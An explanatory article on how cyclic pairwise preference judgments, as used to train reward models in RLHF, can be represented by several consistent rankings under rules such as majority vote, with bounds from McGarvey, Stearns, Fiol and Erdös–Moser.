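# Representing non-transitive preference judgments with several consistent rankings

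## Pairwise judgments, cycles and the single score

Pairwise comparison measures preferences by showing people two things at a time and asking which is better. Developers of AI language models use it on a large scale, having people read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The method suits tasks with no single right answer, such as writing a poem or breaking bad news. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course on training language models that people can usually tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

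Pairwise judgments sometimes form a cycle. Suppose a user asks an AI system whether a mole on their arm could be cancer, and the system writes three responses. Response A is the most accurate, B is the briefest and C is the kindest. People who compare them prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each judgment is reasonable on its own, but no ranking from best to worst is consistent with all three.

An *item* is one of the things being compared, here a response to the mole question. A *pairwise judgment* is a judgment that one of two items is better than the other. A *ranking* orders all the items from best to worst without ties, so ABC means A first, B second, C last. Every ranking is *transitive*, meaning that if it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. A *pattern* specifies the preferred item in every pair, whether or not those preferences fit a ranking. Mathematicians call a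 pattern a tournament because it resembles the results of a competition in which everyone plays everyone else once, with no draws. A *cycle* is a chain of preferences that returns to its start, such as A over B, B over C, C over A.

Three items form three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of judgments. Six match a ranking, and the other two are the cycle above and its reverse. As items are added, the patterns that match a ranking become a tiny minority. With ten items, there are about 35 trillion patterns, of which about 3.6 million match a ranking.

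Long cycles need no separate treatment, because any pattern of judgments that has a cycle also has a cycle of three items. Suppose a longer cycle starts with A over B and B over C. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, dropping B leaves a shorter cycle, and the same argument can be repeated until a three-item cycle is found.

### How a reward model turns comparisons into scores

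In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes far too many new responses during training for people to judge. Developers therefore use a *reward model*, which learns from past pairwise judgments to score how good each new response is. Training then pushes the language model towards responses with high scores.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual way to build a reward model. The developer takes a language model and adds a small final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt (the user's text) and a response. For each pair of responses in the training data, a person has marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. The reward model scores both, and training adjusts it so that the chosen response tends to score higher.

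How much higher depends on an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The standard one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of A and B, the chance that someone prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of log 2, about 0.69, gives two thirds, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

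Training fits the scores by minimizing the average penalty over all judgments, where the penalty for a judgment is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. This moves two scores apart when people nearly all agree on the pair, and closer together when they split evenly. In effect, training pushes the model's probabilities towards each pair's *win rate*, the share of judgments on the pair that favour a given item.

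This is still common practice. Lambert says that almost everyone reduces their data to chosen and rejected responses for Bradley–Terry training. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which proposes an alternative, also describes Bradley–Terry as the predominant model of preferences in RLHF.

### Why no scores fit the cycle

Scores that agreed with the judgments on the mole question would have to satisfy three conditions:

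- r(A) > r(B), because people prefer A to B;
- r(B) > r(C), because people prefer B to C;
- r(C) > r(A), because people prefer C to A.

But r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C) together give r(A) > r(C), which contradicts the last condition.

The argument applies to any system that gives each response one number and predicts that the higher number wins, not just to Bradley–Terry. A larger neural network or a different curve for converting scores to probabilities would therefore not help. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, if no pair ties, scores that agree with every majority preference exist exactly when the preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, some item beats all the others and can take the top score. Among the remaining items, one again beats the rest and can take the next-highest score,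 and so on until every item has a score.

Bradley–Terry scores must match the win rates as well as the directions. By the model's formula, the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) that A beats B must equal r(A) − r(B). Around the cycle, the differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) add up to zero whatever the scores are, so the log-odds must too. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which each response beats the next with a win rate of two thirds. Each step then has log-odds of log 2, so the sum is 3 log 2, about 2.08, rather than zero.

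Data without any cycle can also fail this test, so a poor Bradley–Terry fit is not by itself evidence of a cycle. If A beats B two times in three and B beats C two times in three, Bradley–Terry scores imply that A beats C four times in five. If A actually beats C only three times in five, no scores reproduce all three win rates, even though the ranking ABC agrees with every majority.

Scores can fit the data well even when the preferences form a cycle, because raters may not have compared every pair in it. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, but the data contain only the first two comparisons. Scores in the order A, B, C fit these data, and the preference for C over A is never recorded. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the general point that the fitted scores depend on which comparisons the data set contains. Fitting still returns scores when the data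 contain the whole cycle, a case examined below in the discussion of rater error. Models that take two responses together, instead of scoring each alone, can represent a cycle directly.

### Condorcet's three rankings

Careless judging can produce a cycle, but so can careful judging by people who disagree. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this in 1785, and it is traditionally called the paradox of voting (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*). For example, three people each rank the three responses and answer every comparison from their own ranking.

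| | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | ABC | A | B | A |
| Person 2 | BCA | B | B | C |
| Person 3 | CAB | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A, 2 to 1 | B, 2 to 1 | C, 2 to 1 |

Each person in the table ranks the options consistently, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 would describe any one person's answers without error. Each person disagrees with a different step of the cycle, and only that step, so the other two always outvote them. Pooling the nine answers gives win rates of two thirds at every step, the same figures that Dong and colleagues showed no scores can match. The inconsistency appears only when the answers are pooled, as they are when a developer trains one reward model on everybody's judgments.

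The three groups need not be equal in size. Suppose 40% of people hold ABC, 35% hold BCA and 25% hold CAB. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. Only one group disagrees with each of these preferences, so the majority preferences form a cycle whenever every group is smaller than half of the population.

Real populations would also contain people with the other three rankings, ACB, BAC and CBA, which counteract the cycle. When Liu and colleagues drew the shares of all six rankings at random, about 6% of the draws gave a cycle. They also proved that the chance of finding no cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows, provided that three or more people draw their rankings independently from a Luce model whose weights stay within fixed bounds. A Luce model fills a ranking from the top down and picks each next item with a chance proportional to its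 weight.

The result depends heavily on that proviso, which rules out any response so bad that people reliably put it last. Real batches of responses often include some that nearly everyone rejects. A cycle anywhere in the set also counts for the theorem, even one among responses nobody would want to use. The theorem shows that cycles can arise without an unusual arrangement of opinions, but it is a poor guide to how many cycles a given set of training data contains.

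In Condorcet's case, combining several consistent rankings produces a cycle. One can also work backwards from judgments that no single ranking fits, and look for several rankings that would produce them under some rule, such as majority vote. Whether such rankings exist depends on the rule, on how many rankings are allowed, and on whether they must reproduce the win rates or only which option wins each pair.

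### Raters and rankers

Finding rankings that fit the mole question is quick, because a majority vote over ABC, BCA and CAB gives exactly the observed judgments. It is much less clear whose rankings these are.

The rankings might all belong to one person. The political scientist Hannu Nurmi, in *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption*, imagines someone comparing three universities by publications, teaching and external impact. The three criteria produce rankings arranged as in Condorcet's table, so a person who sides with the majority of criteria on each pair ends up with a cycle. Similarly, if the three responses rank ABC on accuracy, BCA on brevity and CAB on kindness, a single careful reader who goes by two criteria out of three will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, had already set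 out a theory that predicts circular preferences in individuals who judge by numerous criteria.

Researchers disagree about whether individuals really behave like this. Liu and colleagues assume that every person has a ranking, and attribute all the inconsistency to pooling people's judgments. Nurmi holds that a person can lack a ranking and still be rational, but his example depends on how the person combines the criteria. Someone who gave each response points for accuracy, brevity and kindness and added them up could never produce a cycle, because each response would have a single score. Nurmi's decision-maker instead counts the criteria on which one response beats another, which ignores how much better it is on each.

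A reader might also switch criteria from pair to pair, comparing A with B on accuracy, B with C on brevity, and C with A on kindness. This produces the same judgments as before, without a vote among criteria. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, explains cycles as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons.

A *rater* is a person or AI model that supplied judgments. A *ranker* is a hypothetical holder of one ranking, assumed by an analyst to explain the judgments. The rankers ABC, BCA and CAB could correspond to three groups of raters or to three criteria in one rater's mind. They could also correspond to nothing at all, if the rater held the ranking ABC but pressed the wrong button when comparing C with A. Finding rankers that reproduce the judgments shows that the judgments are compatible with those rankings, but not that anyone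 holds them.

The rankings that reproduce a set of pairwise judgments can differ widely from the raters' own rankings, even when every rater is consistent and makes no mistakes. For example, three raters might each judge only one pair, as can happen when a developer spreads the work over many people. The first holds the ranking ACB, compares A with B, and picks A. The second holds BAC, compares B with C, and picks B. The third holds CBA, compares C with A, and picks C. The developer's records now contain a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB reproduce this cycle under majority vote, but no rater holds any of them. If all three raters had judged all three pairs, the cycle would have been reversed, with majorities preferring B to A, C to B, and A to C.

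## What it means for several rankings to represent the judgments

When rankings disagree about a pair, combining them into one judgment requires a rule, such as majority vote. A list of rankings *represents* a set of judgments under a rule if applying the rule to every pair gives exactly those judgments.

The number of rankings needed to represent the judgments depends heavily on the rule. The table shows five rules applied to the mole question, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

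| Rule | A beats B when | Rankings that give the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | every ranking has A above B | none, however long the list |
| At least one | some ranking has A above B | two, such as ABC and CBA |
| Sequence | the first criterion that separates them favours A | one, ABC, after a test that removes A when C is present |
| Majority | more than half of the rankings have A above B | three: ABC, BCA and CAB |
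| Coalitions | all members of some coalition have A above B | the same three, grouped in pairs |

### Unanimity

Under the unanimity rule, A beats B if and only if every ranking has A above B. If A beats B and B beats C, then every ranking has A above B and B above C. Each ranking is transitive, so each also has A above C, which means A beats C. The results of this rule are therefore always transitive, and no list of rankings can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

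Two responses are *incomparable*, meaning that neither beats the other, when the rankings disagree about which is better. The rankings ABC and BAC agree that C is worst but disagree about A and B, so only A and B are incomparable. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB do not agree on any pair, so every pair is incomparable.

A partial order is a transitive set of preferences that may leave some pairs of items incomparable. Dushnik and Miller (1941) proved in *Partially Ordered Sets* that every partial order comes from some list of rankings under unanimity. For each incomparable pair, they take two rankings that respect all the existing preferences, one with the first item higher and one with the second higher. All the rankings then agree on every preference in the partial order, and at least two disagree on each incomparable pair.

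Dushnik and Miller called the smallest number of rankings that can represent a partial order its *dimension*, and showed that it can be arbitrarily large. Their example fits a judge who reads several texts, each as a draft and as a revision. The judge prefers every revision to the drafts of the other texts, but cannot choose between a draft and its own revision, and has no other preferences. To keep draft 1 and revision 1 incomparable, some ranking must put draft 1 above revision 1. That ranking cannot also put draft 2 above revision 2, because that would create a cycle: draft 1 above revision 1, revision 1 above draft 2, draft 2 above revision 2, and revision 2 above draft 1. The same is true of any two texts, so the judge's preferences require at least one ranking per text.

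Economists use the same rule with numerical scores instead of rankings and call it multi-utility representation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies it to decision-makers who have several utility functions. The paper treats two options as incomparable if these functions disagree about them. It distinguishes this from the case where a decision-maker chooses at random because the options are almost equally good.

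The unanimity rule suits raters who are allowed to say that they cannot decide. If raters must pick a winner in every pair, the rankings have to agree on every pair, so they are all the same ranking and can represent no more than a single ranking could.

### Agreement from at least one ranking

Under a much weaker rule, A beats B if at least one ranking has A above B. The rankings ABC and CBA then reproduce the cycle, because ABC has A above B and B above C, and CBA has C above A.

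A ranking and its reverse disagree about every pair, so whichever item a rater picks, one of the two rankings supports the choice. Two rankings can therefore support any pattern of pairwise judgments on any number of items, including a cycle and its reverse. As an explanation, this is empty because no pairwise judgment could count against it.

The rule also allows two items to beat each other. One remedy is to read "beats" as "is at least as good as" and treat such pairs as ties. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) describes a person with such preferences as having several rational selves, any one of which can justify a choice. But A is then strictly better than B only if no ranking has B above A, which is the unanimity rule again. ABC and CBA therefore produce a three-way tie instead of a cycle.

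### Choices from larger menus

Two rankings are often not enough when people choose from more than two items at a time. For example, the rankings ABCD and DCBA cannot explain why someone picks B from A, B and C, because one ranking puts A first and the other puts C first.

In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) studied how several rankings can explain a choice function, which records the one item chosen from each possible menu. The rankings explain the choice function if each chosen item is the best on its menu according to at least one of them.

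They proved that N − 1 rankings are enough for any choice function on N items. The proof starts with any item Z that the person does not choose from the full menu. Each of the other N − 1 items gets a ranking with that item first and Z second. If the person chooses an item other than Z from a menu, the ranking with that item first explains the choice. If the person chooses Z, the menu must be missing at least one item, and the ranking with that missing item first and Z second makes Z the best item available.

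Almost all choice functions need this many rankings. Suppose that N − 2 rankings were enough for some choice function. Then at least two items would come first in none of them. Call two such items X and Y, labelled so that X is above Y in at most half of the rankings. Now take any menu that contains X, Y and the top item of every ranking that has X above Y. No ranking can explain a choice of X from this menu, because the rankings with X above Y put their own top items first, and the others place Y above X. The person must therefore never choose X from any such menu.

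The number of these menus grows exponentially with N, so a random choice function almost never meets the condition. With 20 items there are at least 512 such menus, and Kalai and colleagues' formula implies that fewer than 0.2% of choice functions can be represented by fewer than 19 rankings.

Kalai and colleagues consider an explanation less meaningful the more rankings it uses. This is reasonable at the extremes, because one ranking is the usual economic standard of rationality and N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any behaviour.

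An intermediate number of rankings can mislead, because some simple habits take many rankings to represent. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, to avoid looking greedy, needs only one ranking, by size, to follow this habit. But if every choice must be the best available slice under one of the rankings, representing the choices from N slices takes log₂ N rankings, rounded up, or three for eight slices and ten for a thousand. A voter who always picks the median candidate on a left–right scale requires even more, between 40 and 91 rankings for 100 candidates. A high count can therefore mean that the analyst has chosen the wrong rule to explain the choices, rather than that the person is confused.

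Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is crude. They discuss a diner who picks chicken when the choice is chicken or steak, but picks steak when frog's legs are also on the menu. Two rankings explain this, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The explanation is convincing partly because it is easy to state when each ranking applies, and perhaps because the diner takes frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen, but counting rankings takes neither reason into account.

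The rankings alone do not determine what the person will choose. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with the rankings ABC and CAB. These rankings can explain both someone who picks C from A and C but A from all three items, and someone who picks A from A and C but C from all three. Predicting these choices also requires knowing which ranking the person applies to each menu.

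### Criteria applied in sequence

People often narrow their options in stages. An employer might first drop applicants who lack a required skill and then pick the best of the rest. Manzini and Mariotti (2007) showed in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* that applying criteria in a fixed order can produce cycles.

In the mole example, a reader might first score each response on how firmly it urges the user to see a doctor. Suppose A scores 1, B scores 2 and C scores 3. The reader ignores a difference of one point, but discards any response that scores two points below another available response. The reader then picks the most accurate remaining response, where the order from most to least accurate is ABC.

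- Between A and B, neither is two points behind, so the reader picks A as the more accurate.
- Between B and C, neither is two points behind, so the reader picks B.
- Between C and A, the reader discards A, which leaves C.

This produces the cycle with only one full ranking, plus a test that removes A whenever C is present. The test must leave some pairs undecided, because a full ranking applied first would settle every choice, and the accuracy ranking would have no effect.

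The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed thresholds of this kind in 1969 to explain circular preferences. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, extended the idea from pairs to larger menus. They proved that, for a finite set of items, sequences of criteria with thresholds can explain exactly the same choices as sequences of criteria that are free of cycles. This holds even if each criterion only sorts items into good, neutral and bad.

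The sequential rule is too flexible when the data are only pairwise judgments, because one ranking and one test can reproduce any pattern of them. Any ranking will do. The test is applied first and removes the higher-ranked item from each pair on which the rater disagreed with the ranking. The ranking then decides the remaining pairs, so the result matches every judgment.

Larger menus make the rule testable. Offered all three responses, the reader above would discard A and then pick B, which is more accurate than C. Two other readers could give the same pairwise judgments for different reasons:

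- One removes B when A is present, then uses the ranking BCA, and picks C from all three.
- The other removes C when B is present, then uses the ranking CAB, and picks A from all three.

Asking each reader for the best of the three would tell these explanations apart, which no number of further pairwise questions could do.

Some choices cannot be explained by any sequence of criteria, however long. Manzini and Mariotti (2005), in *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, an earlier version of their 2007 paper, proved that if a sequence of criteria determines the choices, an item that beats every other item on a menu in pairwise choices must also win the full menu. For each rival, the first criterion that separates the two must favour the winner. That criterion eliminates the rival before any later criterion could favour it, so no rival can eliminate the winner. Suppose the diner would also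 pick chicken over frog's legs. Chicken then beats both alternatives in pairs, so no sequence of criteria explains why the diner picks steak from all three. Two rankings do explain it under the rule of Kalai and colleagues.

For two criteria, Manzini and Mariotti give an exact test with two conditions. If someone chooses the same item from each of two menus, they must also choose it when the menus are combined. If they choose steak over fish when these are the only dishes, and still choose steak when a large selection of pizzas is added, they must not choose fish from a menu of steak, fish and only some of those pizzas.

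The 2005 paper also cites experiments to show that individuals, as well as groups, produce cycles. In one by Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, 64% of participants produced at least one cycle among three options. That figure includes people who did so only once, so some of the cycles may be mistakes.

### Majorities and coalitions

Majority rule produces the cycle only with all three of Condorcet's rankings, because a majority of two rankings means both, and preferences shared by both cannot form a cycle. With enough rankings, majority rule can reproduce any pattern of preferences, as the next section shows. Mixtures of rankings, discussed later, also represent the size of each majority.

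Alcantud and colleagues compared majority rule with the rule that one supporter is enough, in a setting where people can accept several items from a menu or none. Their "voters" need not have rankings and may have circular preferences. They proved that the two rules can explain exactly the same behaviour, namely any in which an item accepted from a menu is still accepted when other items are removed.

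The number of voters can nevertheless differ greatly. A reader might accept any of six responses, except that a plain one becomes unacceptable when three or more of the others are available. Five voters can represent these judgments under majority rule if each objects to the plain response whenever a different one of the five rivals is present. With two rivals present, three of the five voters still accept it, but with three rivals only two do.

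If one supporter is enough for a response to be accepted, reproducing the same behaviour takes at least ten voters. The plain response needs a supporter when it appears with any of the ten possible pairs of rivals. A voter who supported it against two different pairs would also support it against all the rivals in those pairs together. But there would be at least three of those rivals, and the reader rejects the plain response in that case, so each pair needs its own voter. Saying that someone's choices reflect five or ten points of view is therefore meaningless without specifying the rule for combining them.

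Coalition rules include unanimity, majority and single-supporter rules as special cases. A *coalition* is any group of rankings, or of utility functions, that an analyst treats as able to decide together. Hara and colleagues count one option as at least as good as another if every coalition has at least one member that places it at least as high. If each ranking forms its own coalition, the rule requires unanimity. If all the rankings form a single coalition, one supporting ranking is enough.

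With three rankings, majority rule corresponds to three coalitions of two. ABC and CAB agree that A is better than B, ABC and BCA agree that B is better than C, and BCA and CAB agree that C is better than A. Any two coalitions share a member, so one cannot agree that A is better than B while another agrees that B is better than A, because the shared member would have to hold both views.

A cycle is possible here because no ranking belongs to all three coalitions. If one did, it would agree with every strict preference that any coalition could impose, and since a ranking has no cycles, those preferences would have none either. Hara and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, preferences that compare every pair of lotteries are free of cycles exactly when some set of coalitions with a common member represents them.

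The drawback of this generality is that coalitions can fit almost any judgments. Nishimura and Ok (2016), in *Utility representation of an incomplete and nontransitive preference relation*, proved that every continuous preference relation on a compact space, even one with gaps and cycles, can be represented by some set of coalitions. On a finite set of items, these technical conditions always hold, so every set of judgments has such a representation. *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) objects that this kind of representation also requires a lot of information, because one must specify a set of sets of functions. For the mole question, representing three judgments would take three rankings and a list of coalitions.

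### Whether enough rankings can explain anything

A general result suggests that this problem extends beyond coalitions. In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2015) studied models in which several selves, each with its own preferences, jointly determine a person's choices. They found that such models typically have no testable implications unless the number of selves is limited, even if the researcher knows exactly how the selves' preferences combine.

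They count how often a choice function violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that removing options someone did not choose should not change their choice. The number of selves that guarantees an explanation rises in proportion to the number of violations. In a working paper on the same problem, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2008) found that, under one further assumption, at most five "reasons" are generally enough for each "mistake". An analyst who is free to keep adding selves can therefore explain away every anomaly.

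This is a serious objection to explaining pairwise judgments by majority rule over several rankings, because majority rule can reproduce any pattern of judgments if the list of rankings is long enough. It does not apply to every rule. However many rankings or criteria one adds, unanimity still excludes cycles, and sequential criteria still exclude some choices from larger menus.

The objection is much weaker against a claim about a small number of rankings, because such a claim can be false. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings, so there are about 1.4 × 10⁵⁵ ways to choose three of them in order. There are about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷ possible patterns of judgments on 20 items. Under any rule fixed in advance, three rankings can therefore account for fewer than 1% of the patterns. The claim that three rankings explain a rater's judgments on 20 items is empirical, and most possible patterns of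 judgments would refute it.

With three items, the same claim is uninformative, because three rankings can reproduce all eight possible patterns under majority rule. Three copies of one ranking give each of the six consistent patterns, and Condorcet's arrangements give the two cycles. That ABC, BCA and CAB fit the mole question is therefore no evidence that three points of view exist. Fitting judgments with a few rankings is informative only when there are enough items that so few rankings could fail to fit.

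Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022), in *Bounded rationality is rare*, found something similar for most economic models of imperfectly rational choice. The share of choice functions that these models can explain approaches zero as the number of items grows, and numerical estimates show that it is small even for small sets. The models therefore rule out most possible choice functions. But real people do not choose at random, so fitting their choices better than random ones is only weak evidence for a model. Raters who broadly agree that some responses are good and others bad will produce judgments close to a single ranking, and a few extra rankings may fit the remaining disagreements even if those disagreements are only mistakes.

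Ambrus and Rozen recommend gathering reliable information about the number of selves. For example, a developer who knows in advance that raters judge responses on three criteria can test whether three rankings are enough. If the developer instead keeps adding rankings until the fit is perfect, the final number only describes the judgments under the chosen rule.

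## How a majority of rankings reproduces any pattern, and how many it takes

McGarvey (1953) proved in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* that majority rule can reproduce any pattern of judgments given enough rankings. Later authors worked out roughly how many are needed.

A *majority representation* of a pattern is a list of rankings in which more than half of the rankings agree with the judgment on each pair. The *majority dimension* of a pattern is the length of its shortest majority representation, which is three for the mole question. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "majority dimension", while other authors call it the McGarvey number. Dushnik and Miller's dimension is a different quantity because it counts rankings under a unanimity rule instead of majority rule.

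### Two rankings for each judgment

For each judgment "x over y", McGarvey adds two rankings to the list. *Errata for “Topics on Tournaments”* (2026), a set of corrections to a textbook by John Moon, writes them out as follows:

- x, then y, then all the other items in some order;
- all the other items in the reverse of that order, then x, then y.

Both rankings put x above y, but they disagree on every other pair. The remaining items all appear below x and y in one ranking and above them, in reverse order, in the other. The two rankings therefore add two votes for x over y and cancel out on every other pair.

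Repeating this for every judgment gives a majority representation of the whole pattern. The *margin* on a pair is the number of rankings that agree with the judgment minus the number that disagree. Here it is always two, because the two rankings added for that pair agree with the judgment and the others cancel out. The method also handles ties, since a pair with no rankings added for it stays tied.

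For the mole question, the construction gives six rankings:

- ABC and CAB, for A over B;
- BCA and ABC, for B over C;
- CAB and BCA, for C over A.

Each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB appears twice, so each judgment wins by four votes to two. If only one copy of each is kept, the same judgments win by two votes to one, and the three remaining rankings are Condorcet's example.

Suppose the system writes a fourth response, D, which people prefer to C but not to A or B. There are now six judgments, so the construction gives twelve rankings.

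| Judgment | Judgment first, then the rest | The rest reversed, then the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | ABCD | DCAB |
| B over C | BCAD | DABC |
| C over A | CABD | DBCA |
| A over D | ADBC | CBAD |
| B over D | BDAC | CABD |
| D over C | DCAB | BADC |

Seven rankings agree with each judgment and five disagree. For example, C is above A in both rankings of the third row and in one ranking of each of the other rows.

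Three rankings, rather than twelve, are enough for this pattern. The method is to start with a ranking that agrees with most of the judgments and add two rankings for each judgment it gets wrong. The ranking ABDC agrees with everything except C over A. Adding CABD and DBCA outvotes it on that pair. On the other five pairs the two added rankings cancel, so ABDC determines the majority. The same method, starting from ABC, gives Condorcet's list for the original mole question.

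The shortcut always at least roughly halves the number of rankings. Either a ranking or its reverse agrees with at least half of the judgments, so n items need at most 1 + n(n − 1)/2 rankings, compared with n(n − 1) in the original construction. For 100 items, that is 4,951 instead of 9,900.

### Adding items two at a time

In 1959 Richard Stearns showed that the number of rankings needed for n items grows at most linearly with n, rather than with its square. If ties are allowed, n + 2 rankings are enough when n is even and n + 1 when n is odd. If they are not, one fewer is enough in each case.

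Fiol's *A Note on the Voting Problem* (2012) improves on this for patterns without ties, with a result that dates from 1992. The method builds up the pattern two items at a time, adding two rankings at each step.

Suppose r rankings, where r is odd, already represent the judgments on some of the items. The next two items are X and Y, and people prefer X to Y. Fiol puts the new items at opposite ends of each existing ranking. Y goes at the top and X at the bottom in (r + 1)/2 of the rankings, and their positions are reversed in the other (r − 1)/2. Judgments among the old items do not change. Y now beats every old item, every old item beats X, and Y beats X, each by a margin of one ranking.

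Some of these results are wrong, and two more rankings correct them. They depend on how each old item compares with X and Y:

- group W contains the items that beat both X and Y;
- group M contains the items that lose to X but beat Y;
- group L contains the items that lose to both;
- group K contains the items that beat X but lose to Y, and so form a cycle with them.

One new ranking has the order W, X, M, Y, L, K. The other has the order K, X, L, M, W, Y and reverses the items inside each group.

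The two new rankings list the old items in opposite orders, so their votes cancel on every pair of old items. Both rankings put X above Y, X above the items in M and L, and the items in W and M above Y. These are exactly the pairs the majority previously had wrong, and the two added votes turn each loss by one into a win by one. The new votes cancel on all remaining pairs, so the results that were already correct don't change.

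A single ranking is enough for the first items if they contain no cycle, so it helps to start with as many such items as possible. Stearns found a simple way to choose them. Among 100 items, the average number of wins is 49.5, so some item beats at least 50 others. Among those 50, some item beats at least 25, and continuing in the same way leaves at least 12, 6, 3 and finally 1. The seven items picked this way form no cycle, because each beats all those picked after it.

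Every pattern on n items contains at least k + 1 items with no cycle among them, where k is log₂ n (the logarithm of n to base 2) rounded down, or the number of times one can halve n without going below 1. Fiol concludes that n − k rankings are enough if one of n and k is even and the other odd, and n − k + 1 otherwise. For 100 items, k is 6. The construction starts with six items rather than seven, so that an even number remains, and adds the other 94 in 47 steps, which gives 1 + 94 = 95 rankings.

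### Settling many judgments with two rankings

The original construction uses more rankings than necessary because each pair of rankings settles only one judgment. Erdös and Moser (1964), in *On the Representation of Directed Graphs as Unions of Orderings*, showed how two rankings can settle many judgments at once.

Suppose A and B each beat both C and D. The rankings ABCD and BADC agree on all four judgments. They disagree on A against B and on C against D, so their votes on those pairs cancel. The same method works for a block of any size, as long as every item in its upper group beats every item in its lower group.

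Several blocks with no items in common can share the same two rankings. One ranking lists the blocks from first to last, and the other lists them from last to first. The two rankings put items from different blocks in opposite orders, so their votes on those pairs cancel. The order of items within each block determines the judgments within that block.

Erdös and Moser work in rounds, each time choosing the collection of blocks that settles the most remaining judgments and adding two rankings for it. They prove that as long as a fixed share of the judgments remains, some collection settles at least a constant times n log n of them. A pattern has about n²/2 judgments, and dividing this by n log n suggests a number of rounds proportional to n/log n. Later rounds settle fewer judgments each, but so few remain by then that the total number of rounds is still proportional to n/log n.

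The constant in the proof is very large, with the main stage alone allowing for up to 2¹⁶ (65,536) times n/log n pairs of rankings. The proven bound improves on Fiol's only when the number of items has tens of thousands of digits, so Fiol's is more useful for any set of responses that people could judge. The 1964 result establishes the rate of growth for very large sets.

### Why the shortest list is odd

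If a pattern has no ties, its majority dimension is odd. With an even number of rankings, every margin is even, so the majority for each judgment is at least two votes. Removing any one ranking reduces a margin by at most one, so every judgment keeps its majority and the even-length list cannot have been the shortest.

For example, deleting any one of the twelve rankings for the mole question with four responses leaves eleven that represent the same judgments. Adding one doesn't change the judgments either. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein point out in a handbook chapter on tournaments that no single extra voter can change the outcome of McGarvey's construction.

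Bachmeier and colleagues show that the majority dimension of any pattern with a tie is instead even, because an odd number of rankings cannot split evenly on a pair. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C, but are evenly split between A and C. Two rankings cannot produce this pattern, because both would have to put A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C. Four rankings can produce it, with ABC appearing twice and BCA and CAB once each. Replacing one strict preference in the cycle with a tie therefore raises the dimension from three to four.

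### A lower bound from counting

None of the constructions shows that long lists are necessary. The count made earlier for three rankings of 20 items does, once it is extended to any number of rankings and items. There are n! rankings of n items, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n, so there are (n!)^k ways to list k rankings in order. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs can go either way, which makes 2^(n(n − 1)/2) patterns without ties. A list of rankings represents at most one such pattern. To represent them all, k must therefore satisfy

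(n!)^k ≥ 2^(n(n − 1)/2), or k ≥ n(n − 1) / (2 log₂ n!).

Since n! is less than nⁿ for n above 1, this requires more than (n − 1)/(2 log₂ n) rankings. The lower bound grows at the same rate, n/log n, as the upper bound of Erdös and Moser.

Stearns had already used a counting argument of this kind in 1959. Allowing ties gives each pair three possible outcomes instead of two, so there are more patterns to cover. Bachmeier and colleagues give his bound as more than 0.55 n/ln n rankings for large n, where ln is the natural logarithm.

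For 100 items there are 4,950 pairs, and so 2⁴⁹⁵⁰ patterns. The number of rankings, 100!, is about 2 to the power 524.8. There are therefore about 2⁴⁷²³ lists of nine rankings, so nine rankings can represent fewer than one pattern in 10⁶⁸. There are about 2⁵²⁴⁸ lists of ten rankings, which is more than the number of patterns, so counting alone does not rule out ten. But the shortest list for a pattern without ties always has an odd number of rankings, so any pattern that ten rankings can represent needs at most nine. Almost every pattern on 100 items therefore needs at least eleven.

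The table compares bounds on the number of rankings needed for patterns without ties. The first three columns of bounds give numbers that are enough for every pattern, and the last gives a number that at least one pattern needs.

| Items | Enough (McGarvey's construction) | Enough (Stearns, 1959) | Enough (Fiol's construction) | Required by some pattern (counting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
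| 20 | 380 | 21 | 17 | 5 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 101 | 95 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,001 | 991 | 59 |

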